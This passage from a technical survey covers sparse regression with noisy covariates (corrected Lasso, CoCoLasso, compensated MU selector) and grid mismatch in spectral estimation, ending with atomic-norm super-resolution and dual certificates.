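Missing data is a convenient case because the analyst can estimate the added variance from the data and the fraction of entries missing at random. In simulations with 10 per cent missing entries and δ = 0.1, compensation raised the number of exact recoveries out of 100 from 36 to 54 with one true variable, and from 58 to 88 with five. With ten it rose only from 1 to 11, and the coefficient error didn't improve.

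The compensated selector still needs the tolerance μ. With μ = 0, it kept more variables than the uncompensated one, 80 against 70 for one true variable and 117 against 92 for ten. Its squared error with ten was 1.21, against 0.45. Rosenbaum and Tsybakov write that compensation always reduces the number of selected variables, but these figures from their own tables contradict that. A likely reason is that the inflated diagonal also stabilises the estimates. Ridge regression deliberately adds a term like σ_w²I to XᵀX/n for this purpose, and subtracting it removes the stabilisation along with the bias.

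### A corrected Lasso that is no longer convex

The same idea works for the Lasso. Its objective depends on the data only through XᵀX/n (the Gram matrix) and Xᵀy/n. Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *High-dimensional regression with noisy and missing data*, replace these with unbiased estimates. If Σ_w is the covariance matrix of the measurement errors, the estimates are

Γ̂ = ZᵀZ/n − Σ_w and γ̂ = Zᵀy/n.

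Only the Gram matrix needs correcting, because the errors in Z are unrelated to y. The corrected Lasso then minimises ½θᵀΓ̂θ − γ̂ᵀθ + λ‖θ‖₁.

Subtracting σ_w²I from ZᵀZ/n creates a new problem when p is larger than n. The matrix ZᵀZ/n has rank at most n, so at least p − n of its eigenvalues are zero. The subtraction changes each of these to −σ_w², so the quadratic loss curves downward in the corresponding directions. With 100 observations of 500 covariates, there are at least 400 such directions.

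An example with one observation of two covariates shows that the corrected objective can have no minimum. If z = (1, 1) and σ_w² = 0.25, then Γ̂ has diagonal entries of 0.75 and off-diagonal entries of 1. Along θ = (t, −t), the objective is −0.25t² + 2λt, which falls without limit as t grows because the quadratic term eventually outweighs the ℓ₁ penalty. Loh and Wainwright therefore add the constraint ‖θ‖₁ ≤ b₀√k, where k is the number of true variables and b₀ is at least the ℓ₂ norm of the true θ. The constraint ensures that a minimum exists, but there may be several local minima, and in general no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best one.

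They prove that this hardly matters here. With high probability, every vector v satisfies

vᵀΓ̂v ≥ α‖v‖₂² − c(log p/n)‖v‖₁²,

with α equal to half the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_x and c a constant that depends on the noise. For a k-sparse v, ‖v‖₁² is at most k‖v‖₂², so the objective curves upward along v as long as k log p is small compared with n. The directions in which it curves downward spread over many covariates, and moving far along them uses up the ℓ₁ limit quickly.

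Their algorithm, projected gradient descent, takes a step against the gradient Γ̂θ − γ̂, moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the ℓ₁ limit, and repeats. The distance to the best solution shrinks by a constant factor per step until it is about as small as the statistical error, when further precision is no longer useful. In simulations, ten random starting points all led to the same solution.

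For that solution, the coefficient error is at most of order

(σ_z(σ_w + σ_ξ)/λ_min) · ‖θ‖₂ · √(k log p/n),

where σ_z² = σ_x² + σ_w², σ_ξ is the standard deviation of the additive noise and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_x. Even with σ_ξ = 0, a finite sample leaves an error proportional to σ_w, but a sample four times as large halves the bound. Loh and Wainwright checked this scaling with σ_w = 0.2 and 128, 256 and 512 covariates. Plotted against n/(k log p), the three error curves roughly coincided.

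### CoCoLasso

In *CoCoLasso for High-dimensional Error-in-variables Regression*, Datta and Zou (2015) replace Γ̂ with the nearest matrix that has no negative eigenvalues, measuring distance by the largest change to any entry, and then run an ordinary Lasso. In the example with one observation, this changes all four entries to 0.875, so the objective no longer curves downward along (t, −t).

Replacing Γ̂ with the nearest matrix that has no negative eigenvalues loses little accuracy. The true Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues either, so the replacement is at least as close to Γ̂ as the true matrix is. By the triangle inequality, the replacement's largest entrywise error is therefore at most twice that of Γ̂.

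CoCoLasso needs only λ, while the non-convex method also needs the ℓ₁ limit. Most of CoCoLasso's computation goes into finding the nearest matrix, which is a convex problem in p² variables. *Calibrated zero-norm regularized LS estimator for high-dimensional error-in-variables regression* (2018) points this out and proposes an approximation that takes less computation, while *MEBoost* (2017) notes that the matrix has to be found only once. The nearest matrix is also generally not unique, according to *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (2024), so two programs can return different coefficients from the same data. CoCoLasso is still used as a first step in larger procedures. For example, *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Measurement Error Models* (2020) starts from a CoCoLasso estimate when only a fixed number of covariates have errors.

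Datta and Zou also prove that, as the sample grows, CoCoLasso selects the right variables and gives their coefficients the right signs if s² log p/n goes to zero, the true nonzero coefficients are well above s√(log p/n), and no irrelevant covariate is too close to a combination of the relevant ones. The last condition applies to the true covariates, and the ordinary Lasso needs it too.

The table compares the bounds on the coefficient error when there are s true coefficients, each equal to 1. It leaves out constants and the effect of additive noise.

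| Method | What the analyst must know about the errors | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| MU selector | Largest entry, δ | s^1.5 δ |
| Compensated MU selector | Variances | s^1.5 √(log p/n) |
| Non-convex corrected Lasso | Covariance matrix | s √(log p/n) |
| CoCoLasso | Covariance matrix | s^1.5 √(log p/n) |

Datta and Zou describe their bounds as comparable to those of Loh and Wainwright, but when the coefficients are equal, Datta and Zou's bounds are larger by a factor of √s. The extra factor may only be an artifact of the proof.

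The simulations used 100 observations of 250 moderately correlated covariates, each with variance 1. The true coefficients were 3, 1.5 and 2 for three covariates and zero for the rest. With an error standard deviation of 0.75, both methods typically found all three relevant covariates, but CoCoLasso added 11 false ones and the non-convex method added 3. With a standard deviation of 1.25, CoCoLasso found all three and added 10 false ones, while the non-convex method found only two but added none. Both methods' squared errors exceeded half the squared length of θ.

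A correction that works in the limit can still select more false variables than true ones in a sample of 100. The two methods were tuned differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the methods themselves. Datta and Zou chose λ for CoCoLasso with a corrected form of cross-validation, but set the ℓ₁ limit for the other method with the uncorrected form. Uncorrected cross-validation predicts held-out outcomes from noisy covariates, which adds σ_w²‖θ‖₂² to the expected squared error and so biases the choice toward coefficients that are too small. The corrected form instead uses the repaired Gram matrix of the held-out data.

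### Misjudging the error variance

All the corrections except the original MU selector depend on knowing the variance or covariance of the errors. With a single covariate and an assumed variance σ̂², the corrected estimate approaches

θ · σ_x²/(σ_x² + σ_w² − σ̂²).

With σ_x² = 1 and a true error variance of 0.25, as before, the coefficient is 11 per cent too small if we assume half the true error variance and 33 per cent too large if we assume double.

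Overestimating the noise variance is more dangerous when covariates are correlated. In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and true coefficients of 1 and 0, assuming half the true noise variance gives estimates of 0.78 and 0.16, which are still better than those with no correction. Assuming double gives −1.42 and 2.58. The corrected matrix then has a negative eigenvalue even with unlimited data, because the assumed variance exceeds the true one by 0.25, which is more than the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_x, 0.2. The repair step in CoCoLasso limits the resulting error. With λ = 0.2 and the same doubled variance, CoCoLasso returns 1.03 and 0.

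In the theory for the compensated selector, the tolerance μ includes b, the largest error in any estimated variance. The convergence rate still holds if b shrinks as the sample size grows. Otherwise, the bound on the coefficient error levels off at a value proportional to b‖θ‖₁.

Repeated measurements are the standard way to estimate the error variance. Two readings of the same blood pressure differ only by measurement error, so the variance of their difference is twice the error variance. Loh and Wainwright show that their rate still holds when the noise covariance is estimated from n independent observations of the noise.

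A single set of measurements doesn't show how much of a covariate's variance comes from measurement error. A covariate with a measured variance of 1.25 could have a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, or no errors at all. *Errors-in-variables models with dependent measurements* (Rudelson and Zhou, 2017) studies errors that are dependent across observations, such as a seasonal effect on the blood pressure of every patient in a region. Its approach needs only one noisy matrix, but has to assume that the total variance of either the true covariates or the errors is known, since otherwise the two cannot be told apart.

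They also cite a variant of OMP that finds the support without using the error variance, provided that the number of true variables is known, the covariates are uncorrelated with equal variances, and so are their errors. This is plausible because Zᵀy/n approaches Σ_xθ whatever the error variance. For uncorrelated covariates of variance 1, Σ_xθ equals θ, so the largest inner products with y indicate the true variables.

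### From regression to a fixed dictionary

The two problems have the same algebra, but n is the number of observations in regression and the dimension of the signal in sparse coding. In a regression on patient data, each new patient adds a row to X and a new row of errors to Ξ, while θ stays the same. In sparse coding, a camera with a million pixels gives a million rows, however many scenes it photographs.

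The original MU selector applies to dictionaries without changes, since its analysis takes the error as fixed and requires only a bound on its entries. But its guarantee is of little use for a typical dictionary. In the earlier example with 65,536 randomly tilted atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the largest entry of E is about 2.7 after rescaling the atoms to a mean square of 1. For 64 equal coefficients, the guarantee requires the largest entry to be below 1/128.

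Subtracting the bias also works to some extent if the errors of different atoms are random, unrelated to the atoms, and of known size. In high dimensions, the inner products for a single dictionary are then close to their expected values. For the 64 active atoms, the correction would raise the average coefficient from about 0.9 to about 1.

The correction would not remove the false activations. Their estimated maximum of 0.26 came from √K sin θ √(2 ln n/m), where θ is the angle between an atom and its estimate. This has the same form as the error that remains in regression after the correction, σ_w‖θ‖₂√(log p/n), where θ is instead the coefficient vector. A statistician can halve the regression error by collecting data from four times as many patients, but the dictionary's dimension m is fixed at 4,096, so the false activations can't be reduced in the same way.

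The corrections also assume that the errors are independent of the covariates, which may not hold. They subtract ΞᵀΞ/n and rely on XᵀΞ/n vanishing. In a dictionary D with error E, if the error tilts one atom toward another, the corresponding entry of DᵀE does not vanish, however many rows there are. Knowing the variance of the errors doesn't help, because it doesn't show which atom tilts toward which.

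## Why does a finer grid not remove basis mismatch?

When a dictionary comes from sampling a continuous parameter, a true atom missing from the dictionary lies between two neighbouring atoms that are in it, so we know the direction of the error. Sampling the parameter more finely brings the nearest atom closer to the true one, but also makes neighbouring atoms harder to tell apart.

Radar is a typical case. The echo from an object is a copy of the transmitted pulse, with a delay that depends on distance and a frequency shift that depends on speed. Chi and Ferreira Da Costa (2019), in *Harnessing Sparsity over the Continuum*, list similar problems in sonar, fluorescence microscopy and recordings of neurons, where the unknowns are delays, positions or frequencies. In spectrum analysis, the signal is a sum of a few pure tones,

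y(t) = Σ c_k e^(i2πf_k t),

with unknown frequencies f_k and amplitudes c_k. To turn this into sparse coding, engineers choose a grid of frequencies and make one atom for each grid point. The code is then sparse only if the true frequencies are on the grid.

### A tone halfway between two grid points

For N equally spaced samples, the standard grid has N frequencies, and the tone at grid point j completes exactly j cycles over the record. These N tones, or atoms, are perpendicular to one another and form the Fourier basis. The spacing between neighbouring grid points is called a bin.

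Now let the true tone have a frequency of f bins, where f need not be a whole number. Its inner product with atom j is an average of N complex numbers that rotate at a constant rate:

(1/N) Σ e^(i2π(f − j)t/N), with t running from 0 to N − 1.

This is a geometric series, and its sum has the magnitude

|sin π(f − j)| / (N |sin(π(f − j)/N)|).

This function is called the Dirichlet kernel. If f is a whole number, the inner product is 1 for the correct atom and 0 for every other atom, because their numerators are zero. If f lies between grid points, the numerator has the same magnitude for every atom, so the inner product shrinks for distant atoms only because the denominator grows.

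For N = 64 and a tone halfway between two grid points, the two nearest atoms each have a coefficient of magnitude 0.64. The magnitudes for the next pairs are 0.21, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.07. They fall roughly as one over the distance, so all 64 coefficients are nonzero, and even the farthest atoms have 0.016. Capturing 99 per cent of the tone's energy takes 32 atoms. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 3.6, although the true code has a single coefficient of 1.

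*A Constrained Random Demodulator for Sub-Nyquist Sampling* (Harms, Bajwa and Calderbank, 2012) describes the effect as turning an *S*-sparse signal into an *aS*-sparse one, where *a* > 1. For this tone, capturing 99 per cent of the energy requires *a* = 32.

### What the theorems of Chi and colleagues prove

In the 2011 journal version of their work, Chi and colleagues bound the effect of a general mismatch. Let x be the K-sparse code on the true atoms and z the code of the same signal in the assumed basis. Then z = (I + M)x, where the matrix M describes the mismatch. Suppose no entry of M exceeds ε in absolute value.

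A position outside the support of x should hold a zero. In z it holds a sum of the true coefficients multiplied by entries of M, which is at most ε‖x‖₁. There are N − K such positions, so the best K-term approximation of z has an ℓ₁ error of at most

(N − K)ε‖x‖₁.

The error can be that large if every leak has size ε and all the leaks into each position have the same phase.

The recovery bound follows from the usual theorem for compressible codes, which limits the ℓ₁ error of basis pursuit to at most C₀ times the error of the best K-term approximation. For δ_2K = 0.1, C₀ is 2.75. With N = 64, K = 4 and ε = 0.01, the best 4-term error is at most 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 times ‖x‖₁, so the recovery error is at most 1.65 times ‖x‖₁. A mismatch of 1 per cent per entry is therefore enough to make the bound larger than the ℓ₁ norm of the true code.

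This upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so it doesn't show that recovery fails. For tones, the bound is also loose. An offset of 0.01 bins leaks about 0.01 into each of the nearest wrong atoms, so ε is 0.01, but much less leaks into more distant atoms. Summing the Dirichlet kernel gives a total leakage of about 0.086 per unit of coefficient, a seventh of what the theorem allows for. With this total, the same recovery theorem bounds the error by 0.24‖x‖₁.

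The linear growth with N also comes from allowing every entry of M to be equally large. The leakage of a real tone, measured by the sum of absolute coefficients, grows only with the logarithm of N. For a half-bin offset, this sum rises from 3.6 with 64 samples to 5.4 with 1,024.

### The experiments

The claim that mismatch harms basis pursuit therefore rests on simulations. Chi and colleagues report that basis pursuit performed considerably worse in their numerical examples when the assumed basis didn't match the actual one.

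For example, suppose two tones of equal strength and phase lie at 9.25 and 9.75 bins, and we code all 64 samples with the 64-atom Fourier basis. Only one code reproduces the signal exactly, so basis pursuit with zero tolerance must return it. That code has coefficients of about 0.96 on atoms 9 and 10, 0.22 on atoms 8 and 11, and smaller nonzero ones on all the others. A reader of this code would probably report tones at 9 and 10 bins, with some weaker tones around them. With fewer than 64 measurements, basis pursuit has to recover the same 64 nonzero coefficients from an underdetermined system.

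Linear prediction, a classical method that doesn't use a grid, would find both tones. In a noiseless sum of two tones, each sample is a fixed combination of the previous two, and the weights of that combination determine both frequencies. Four samples are enough to find them. So the information is in the data, and the grid is what prevents basis pursuit from using it. (Linear prediction has its own weakness. Bhaskar, Tang and Recht (2012), in *Atomic norm denoising with applications to line spectral estimation*, point out that Prony's method, the oldest version of the idea, is inherently unstable because it depends on finding the roots of a polynomial.)

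The two-tone example makes the problem look somewhat worse than mismatch alone would. Its tones, at 9.25 and 9.75 bins, are half a bin apart, and the usual limit for telling two tones apart, the Rayleigh length, is about one bin, so part of the difficulty is limited resolution. The single tone at a half-bin offset shows the effect of mismatch more clearly, because it has no neighbouring tone and still activates all 64 atoms.

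A gridded method can still work in practice despite mismatch. Harms and colleagues note that the random demodulator, a sampling device whose theory assumes tones at whole-number frequencies, has worked in laboratory tests, even though real signals are likely to contain tones between those frequencies.

### Why the milder bounds do not apply

Herman and Strohmer's theorem gives a much more reassuring result for small dictionary errors, where the code error grows in proportion to the dictionary error. The two results are compatible because a half-bin offset is too large for the theorem to apply. The nearest atom has a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the true tone, which is an angle of 50 degrees. Even with the most favourable choice of phase, the column distance is 0.85, and the theorem's conditions allow at most 0.19.

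A distance of 0.19 corresponds to an offset of about 0.10 bins. If the true frequencies fall at random, about four in five are farther than this limit from the nearest grid point. The chance that four tones all fall within it is about 0.2 per cent.

The two theorems also measure the error from different codes. Herman and Strohmer measure the result's distance from x, the sparse code on the true atoms, and use a tolerance to allow for the misfit. Chi and colleagues measure its distance from z, the exact code in the assumed basis, which is not sparse when the tones are off the grid.

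### What refinement costs

Nichols and colleagues describe the straightforward remedy of oversampling the frequencies. With a refinement factor of F, the grid points are 1/F bins apart, so no tone is more than 1/(2F) bins from the nearest grid point. The table gives the consequences for 64 samples.

| Refinement factor F | Largest offset, in bins | Column distance at that offset | Cosine between neighbouring atoms |
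|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.984 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.996 |

The third column falls in proportion to 1/F. Fannjiang and Liao (2011) found the same in simulations in *Coherence-Pattern Guided Compressive Sensing with Unresolved Grids*. The last column, which sets the dictionary's coherence μ, approaches 1. Basis pursuit and OMP both recover every K-sparse code when K < ½(1 + 1/μ), a condition that also makes the code unique (Bajwa and Pezeshki, *Finite Frames for Sparse Signal Processing*). At F = 2 the bound is already down to 1.3, so the guarantee covers only signals made of a single atom.

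Herman and Strohmer's theorem has the same problem. Keeping every offset below about 0.10 bins requires F to be at least 4.8, but keeping the restricted isometry constant below 0.414, even for pairs of neighbouring atoms, requires F to be at most 1.5, so no grid satisfies both conditions. The sharper recovery condition cited earlier, δ_2K < 1/√2, doesn't change this, because F would have to be at least 2.9 and at most 2.3.

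Strohmer (2012), in *Measure What Should be Measured*, calls the situation a conundrum and adds that so many columns also require more computation. According to *When does OMP achieve exact recovery with continuous dictionaries?* (2019), every recovery condition based on coherence or restricted isometry constants fails in the limit of an infinitely fine grid.

*Performance Analysis of Parameter Estimation Using LASSO* (2012) reports that standard solvers run into numerical trouble on dense grids when the penalty λ is small, which is why people use fairly coarse grids. One compromise is to code the signal on a coarse grid, then refine the grid only around the active atoms. *Grid-free compressive beamforming* (2015), which is about finding the direction of sound sources, calls this intuitive but notes that only a continuous formulation avoids the mismatch, particularly when the sources move.

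### From a long tail to pairs

A fine grid changes the leakage from a long tail over 64 atoms to a pair of adjacent atoms. At F = 20, fitting a tone halfway between two grid points with the nearest atom alone leaves a residual of 4.5 per cent. Using both neighbours, with a coefficient of about 0.5 on each, reduces the residual to below 0.1 per cent.

Pairs of neighbouring spikes appear even when the true frequencies are on the grid. A theorem by Duval and Peyré (*Proceedings of the second international Traveling Workshop on Interactions between Sparse models*, 2014) covers spikes whose positions are all grid points. With no noise and no penalty, the gridded problem recovers them exactly, but a small penalty or a little noise produces false spikes at neighbouring grid points. These move closer to the true spikes as the grid becomes finer, but they don't disappear. *Sparse Spikes Deconvolution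 on Thin Grids* (2015) stresses that, contrary to common belief, even arbitrarily small noise prevents the Lasso from finding the correct positions.

The split is fragile because neighbouring atoms are nearly collinear. At F = 20, the factor 1/√(1 − ρ²) for two neighbours is 11, so least squares on such a pair amplifies the noise in each coefficient 11 times, but hardly amplifies the noise in their sum. The data therefore determine how much of the tone lies in that small range of frequencies, but only weakly constrain how it is divided between the two atoms.

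This makes the pairs less harmful than the original leakage. The two coefficients sum to roughly the tone's amplitude, and the average of the two frequencies, weighted by the coefficients, is close to the tone's frequency. But counting active atoms gives twice the true number of tones.

It also explains how the Lasso can work well on a grid that violates the usual conditions. Bhaskar and colleagues found that refining the grid helped the Lasso remove noise and locate the frequencies, even when the true frequencies were off the grid. They point out that their matrix satisfies neither the restricted isometry property nor the usual incoherence bounds. Their error bound doesn't need these conditions because it concerns the reconstructed signal, which doesn't change much however two nearly identical neighbouring atoms share a coefficient. On a fine enough grid, the Lasso solution approximates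 the one from atomic norm minimisation, which allows all frequencies rather than only those on a grid.

### Excluding the neighbours

Fannjiang and Liao keep the fine grid and change the algorithm. They argue that high coherence between two atoms matters little if the signal never contains both. They therefore assume that the true tones are well separated and do not let the algorithm choose atoms that are close together.

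For a threshold η, an atom's coherence band contains all the atoms whose inner product with it exceeds η in absolute value. Band-excluded OMP (BOMP) modifies OMP by excluding two layers of atoms after each selection. The first layer is the chosen atom's band, and the second is the bands of the atoms in the first. BOMP excludes both because the chosen atom may be only a close neighbor of the true one. The true atom is then in the first layer, but its own band can extend into the second.

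Fannjiang and Liao prove that BOMP finds K tones, each to within its own coherence band, if the bands are far enough apart and

η(5K − 4)x_max/x_min + 5‖e‖₂/(2x_min) < 1.

Here x_max and x_min are the largest and smallest coefficients in absolute value, and e includes both the noise and the error from the grid. The first requirement means a separation of about three Rayleigh lengths, or three bins. Neither requirement involves the coherence between neighbours, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as the grid becomes finer.

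But the theorem locates a tone no more precisely than the original coarse grid would, because a coherence band extends about one bin to each side. Its condition is also hard to satisfy. For ten equal tones without noise, η has to be below 1/46, or about 0.022. Fannjiang and Liao used 100 measurements at random times, for which even distant atoms have inner products of around 0.1 by chance. Reducing this to 0.022 would take more than 2,000 measurements. They set η to 0.3 in their simulations, so the theorem doesn't cover those results. Strohmer faults one early answer to the gridding problem for its restrictive assumptions on sparsity and on the range of the coefficients, and for recovering the support only approximately. All of these drawbacks apply here.

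BOMP also struggles when some tones are much stronger than others. If it places a strong tone slightly wrong, the leftover can be larger than a weak tone. Fannjiang and Liao therefore add a second step, local optimisation. It takes the chosen atoms one at a time, tries every other atom in the same band, refits all the coefficients and keeps the atom that leaves the smallest residual. They call the combined method BLOOMP. (Other methods move the atoms off the grid, with a first-order correction to each frequency.)

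*Mismatch and resolution in compressive imaging* (Fannjiang and Liao, 2011) tests OMP, BOMP and BLOOMP on ten tones at least three bins apart, with 100 measurements, 1 per cent noise and a dictionary of 4,000 atoms (F = 20). A run counted as a success if every tone was within one bin of its true position. OMP succeeded only when the tones had equal strength, while BOMP tolerated a ratio of about 5 between the strongest and the weakest, and BLOOMP a ratio of up to 120.

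For equal tones, OMP and BOMP were almost equally robust to noise, so band exclusion helps little in that case. But subspace pursuit and CoSaMP failed badly without it. These methods add many atoms at once, and at F = 20 a coherence band holds about 30 atoms, so most of the atoms they select can come from the band around a single strong tone.

Most of these tests concern coherence more than mismatch. Without noise, BLOOMP succeeded even when the strongest tone was 10¹⁴ times as strong as the weakest. That is only possible if the tones are exactly on the fine grid, since otherwise the error left after fitting the strongest tone would hide the weakest.

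A separate experiment did include the grid error. It used ten tones, the strongest ten times as strong as the weakest, with 5 per cent noise, and varied the refinement factor F. At F = 5 the position errors were large enough to count as failures, but at F = 10 and above the method worked well. This is probably because the strongest tone typically leaves a residual about as large as the weakest tone at F = 5, but only about half as large at F = 10. So a finer grid does reduce the errors from mismatch, provided the algorithm can handle the added coherence.

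The separation requirement is harder to avoid. *Compressed Sensing off the Grid* (2012), which uses no grid, also finds that recovery depends on the separation of the true frequencies, not the coherence of the whole dictionary. Its guarantee requires a separation of about four bins.

Fannjiang and Liao measured how far apart tones must be for their methods to locate them, using ten equally spaced tones of equal strength and no noise. The best method, basis pursuit followed by band exclusion and local optimisation, located the tones almost perfectly down to a spacing of about 1.5 bins. The others needed about 1.7 bins. Below one bin, none of the methods found the right positions, yet their residuals fell toward zero as the spacing shrank. At such spacings, several different sparse codes fit the data almost equally well. This applies to the two tones at 9.25 and 9.75 bins, which are only half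 a bin apart.

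## Can sparse recovery work without a grid?

The alternative to refining a grid is to put every frequency in the dictionary. This infinite dictionary of tones contains each true atom exactly, so the active atoms have no dictionary error. The difficulty is minimising a sum of absolute coefficients over infinitely many atoms.

### The atomic norm

Let A be a set of atoms, finite or infinite, that includes each atom with every sign (or, for complex signals, every phase). The atomic norm of a signal y is the smallest total weight that builds it:

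‖y‖_A = inf { Σ c_k : y = Σ c_k a_k, with every c_k ≥ 0 and every a_k in A }.

*The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) proposed this norm for general sets of atoms. The norm of y is the factor by which the convex hull of the atoms must be scaled for its surface to pass through y.

For a finite dictionary D, the atomic norm of y is the smallest ‖x‖₁ for which Dx = y, and basis pursuit computes it. If the atoms are only the spikes and their negatives, the atomic norm is the ℓ₁ norm of y (*Geometric Inference for General High-Dimensional Linear Inverse Problems*, 2014). The wave w₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) from the small dictionary has an atomic norm of 2 when the atoms are only the four spikes, and 1 when they also include the waves.

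Adding atoms to a dictionary never raises a signal's atomic norm. For the tone halfway between two grid points, the absolute values of the coefficients summed to 3.6 in the 64-atom Fourier basis. With every frequency available, the tone's atomic norm is 1, and its code has a single coefficient.

### A finite problem for infinitely many tones

For tones, the atomic norm is the solution of a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which some matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. *Compressed Sensing off the Grid* gives the program for n samples:

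minimise (1/2n) trace Toep(u) + t/2, such that the matrix with blocks Toep(u), y, y* and t has no negative eigenvalues.

Toep(u) is the Hermitian Toeplitz matrix with first column u. It is constant along each diagonal, so n numbers determine it.

Nothing in the program mentions a frequency. The frequencies come in through a classical lemma of Carathéodory, by which every Toeplitz matrix without negative eigenvalues is a sum

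Toep(u) = Σ d_k a(f_k)a(f_k)*,

where a(f) is the tone of frequency f, the weights d_k are positive and the number of tones is the rank of the matrix. Choosing u therefore amounts to choosing frequencies and weights from the whole continuum.

The condition on the larger matrix implies that y is a combination of these tones, y = Σ c_k a(f_k), and that t · Σ d_k is at least (Σ|c_k|)². The trace divided by n is Σ d_k, so the objective is the average of Σ d_k and t. An average is never below the geometric mean, so the objective is at least Σ|c_k|. It equals the atomic norm when the tones are those of the code with the smallest Σ|c_k|, d_k = |c_k| and t = Σ|c_k|.

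If some samples are missing, the solver treats them as unknowns and returns the complete signal with the smallest atomic norm among those that match the observed samples exactly.

### Reading off the frequencies

Every convex problem of this kind has a dual problem, which most solvers solve at the same time. Here the dual variable is a vector q with one entry per sample and zeros at the unobserved samples. It defines a polynomial

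Q(f) = Σ q_j e^(−i2πjf),

the inner product of q with the tone of frequency f. The dual problem maximises the real inner product of q with the data, subject to |Q(f)| ≤ 1 at every frequency.

At the optimum, this inner product equals the atomic norm, Σ|c_k|. Each tone contributes at most |c_k||Q(f_k)|, so the total can only be that large if |Q(f_k)| = 1 for every active tone. To find the frequencies, one evaluates |Q| with a fast Fourier transform and looks for where it reaches 1. Least squares then gives the coefficients.

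The polynomial can also equal 1 at false frequencies. In the extreme case, all coefficients are positive and q is 1 at the first sample and 0 elsewhere, so Q equals 1 at every frequency. *Compressed Sensing off the Grid* proves that this is rarely a problem in practice, because the usual interior-point solvers converge to an optimal Q that equals 1 only at the true frequencies, if one exists.

### How far apart the tones must be

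In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution*, Candès and Fernandez-Granda (2012) prove exact recovery for the tone problem with time and frequency swapped. Their signal is a set of spikes at unknown positions between 0 and 1, such as stars seen through a telescope, and the data are its Fourier coefficients from −f_c to f_c. The spikes correspond to tones, and the n = 2f_c + 1 coefficients correspond to consecutive samples.

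If every two spikes are at least 2/f_c apart, minimising the atomic norm recovers all the positions and amplitudes exactly from noiseless data. (Distances wrap around, so 0 and 0.75 are 0.25 apart.) For tones, this separation is about four bins. The amplitudes can differ by any amount, and the method doesn't require the number of spikes as input. The theorem allows up to about n/4 spikes, whereas no method can recover more than n/2.

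Fernandez-Granda (2015), in *Super-Resolution of Point Sources via Convex Programming*, lowers the separation to 1.26/f_c. *Compressed Sensing off the Grid* covers the case where only m of the n samples are available, chosen at random. If the s tones have independent random phases, recovery succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ when

m ≥ C max{ log²(n/δ), s log(s/δ) log(n/δ) },

where C is a constant whose value the theorem doesn't give.

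| Data | Amplitudes | Required separation | In bins, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples, n ≥ 257 | Complex | 2/f_c | 4 |
| All samples, n ≥ 257 | Real | 1.87/f_c | 3.7 |
| All samples, n ≥ 2,001 | Complex | 1.26/f_c | 2.5 |
| Random subset of n samples | Random phases | 1/⌊(n − 1)/4⌋ | 4 |

The number of samples in the last row grows with the number of tones and only logarithmically with n. The resolution depends on the time span the samples cover. For 40 random samples out of 256, the required separation is about 0.016, whereas the theorem's formula for 40 consecutive samples would give about 0.1.

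In simulations, the method works at smaller separations than these. Fernandez-Granda finds that recovery from all samples starts to fail near 1/f_c, which is two bins. In the simulations with random samples, the limit appears to be about one bin, and recovery is much more reliable at 1.5 bins. The figures are hard to compare because frequencies drawn at random with a minimum gap of one bin are mostly farther apart than that.

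### Why a certificate proves recovery

The proofs of these theorems all construct a particular dual polynomial, called a dual certificate. Suppose that the true signal is Σ c_k a(f_k) and that some q satisfies three conditions:

- q is zero at every unobserved sample.
- Q(f_k) = c_k/|c_k| at every true frequency.
- |Q(f)| < 1 at every other frequency.

Any competing signal Σ b_l a(g_l) that matches the observed samples has inner product Σ|c_k| with q, the same as the true signal, because q is zero outside those samples. Each tone in the competing signal contributes at most |b_l||Q(g_l)| to this inner product, which is less than |b_l| unless g_l is one of the true frequencies. So if the competing signal contains even one false frequency, Σ|b_l| is greater than Σ|c_k|, and the signal cannot be the minimiser.

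That leaves competitors that use only the true frequencies, with different coefficients. They cannot exist if the true tones are linearly independent on the observed samples. (*Compressed Sensing off the Grid* asks for independence only over the full record, which isn't quite enough. Samples 0 and 2 alone can't distinguish frequency 0 from frequency ½, even though a polynomial satisfying all three conditions exists.)

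Candès and Fernandez-Granda construct Q from narrow bumps, one at each true frequency. They choose the heights to match the required signs and add small multiples of the bumps' derivatives so that each peak falls exactly on its frequency. When the tones are four bins apart, the bumps hardly overlap. The matrix of the linear system for the heights is then close to the identity, so the system has a solution, and the resulting polynomial stays below 1 away from the peaks. A better choice of bump gives the separation of 2.5 bins.

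With random samples, many entries of q must be zero, which randomly distorts the bumps, though their average is still the original bump. The proof shows that, with enough samples, the distorted polynomial stays close to the original at a set of closely spaced frequencies and can't change enough between them to reach 1.

None of this requires the dictionary as a whole to have low coherence, so the near-identical neighbours in an infinite dictionary are no obstacle.

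### Signed and positive amplitudes

When two neighbouring tones have opposite signs, Q has to go from +1 to −1 between them. If the record runs from −f_c to f_c, Bernstein's inequality limits the slope of Q to 2πf_c, so this takes a distance of at least 1/(πf_c), or about 0.64 bins. Two tones of opposite sign half a bin apart therefore have no certificate. The atomic norm minimiser is then a different set of tones with a smaller total weight, even with every sample and no noise. Fernandez-Granda identifies clustered spikes with rapidly changing signs as the hard case for the method.

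Part of the difficulty comes from the data and would affect any algorithm. Fernandez-Granda shows two different signals, each with spikes 0.9/f_c apart, whose low-frequency data are almost indistinguishable for f_c = 1,000. Their supports don't overlap, so subtracting one signal from the other leaves a more tightly packed set of spikes. This difference has almost no low-frequency content, so no method could reliably tell the two signals apart if there were any noise.

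Positive amplitudes are easier because Q only has to equal +1 at each tone. The polynomial

Q(f) = 1 − Π sin²(π(f − f_k))

does this and is below 1 everywhere else. Its degree is the number of tones, so it is available whenever f_c is at least that large, however close the tones are. *Compressed Sensing off the Grid* notes that 2s consecutive samples are enough to recover s positive tones with no limit on resolution.

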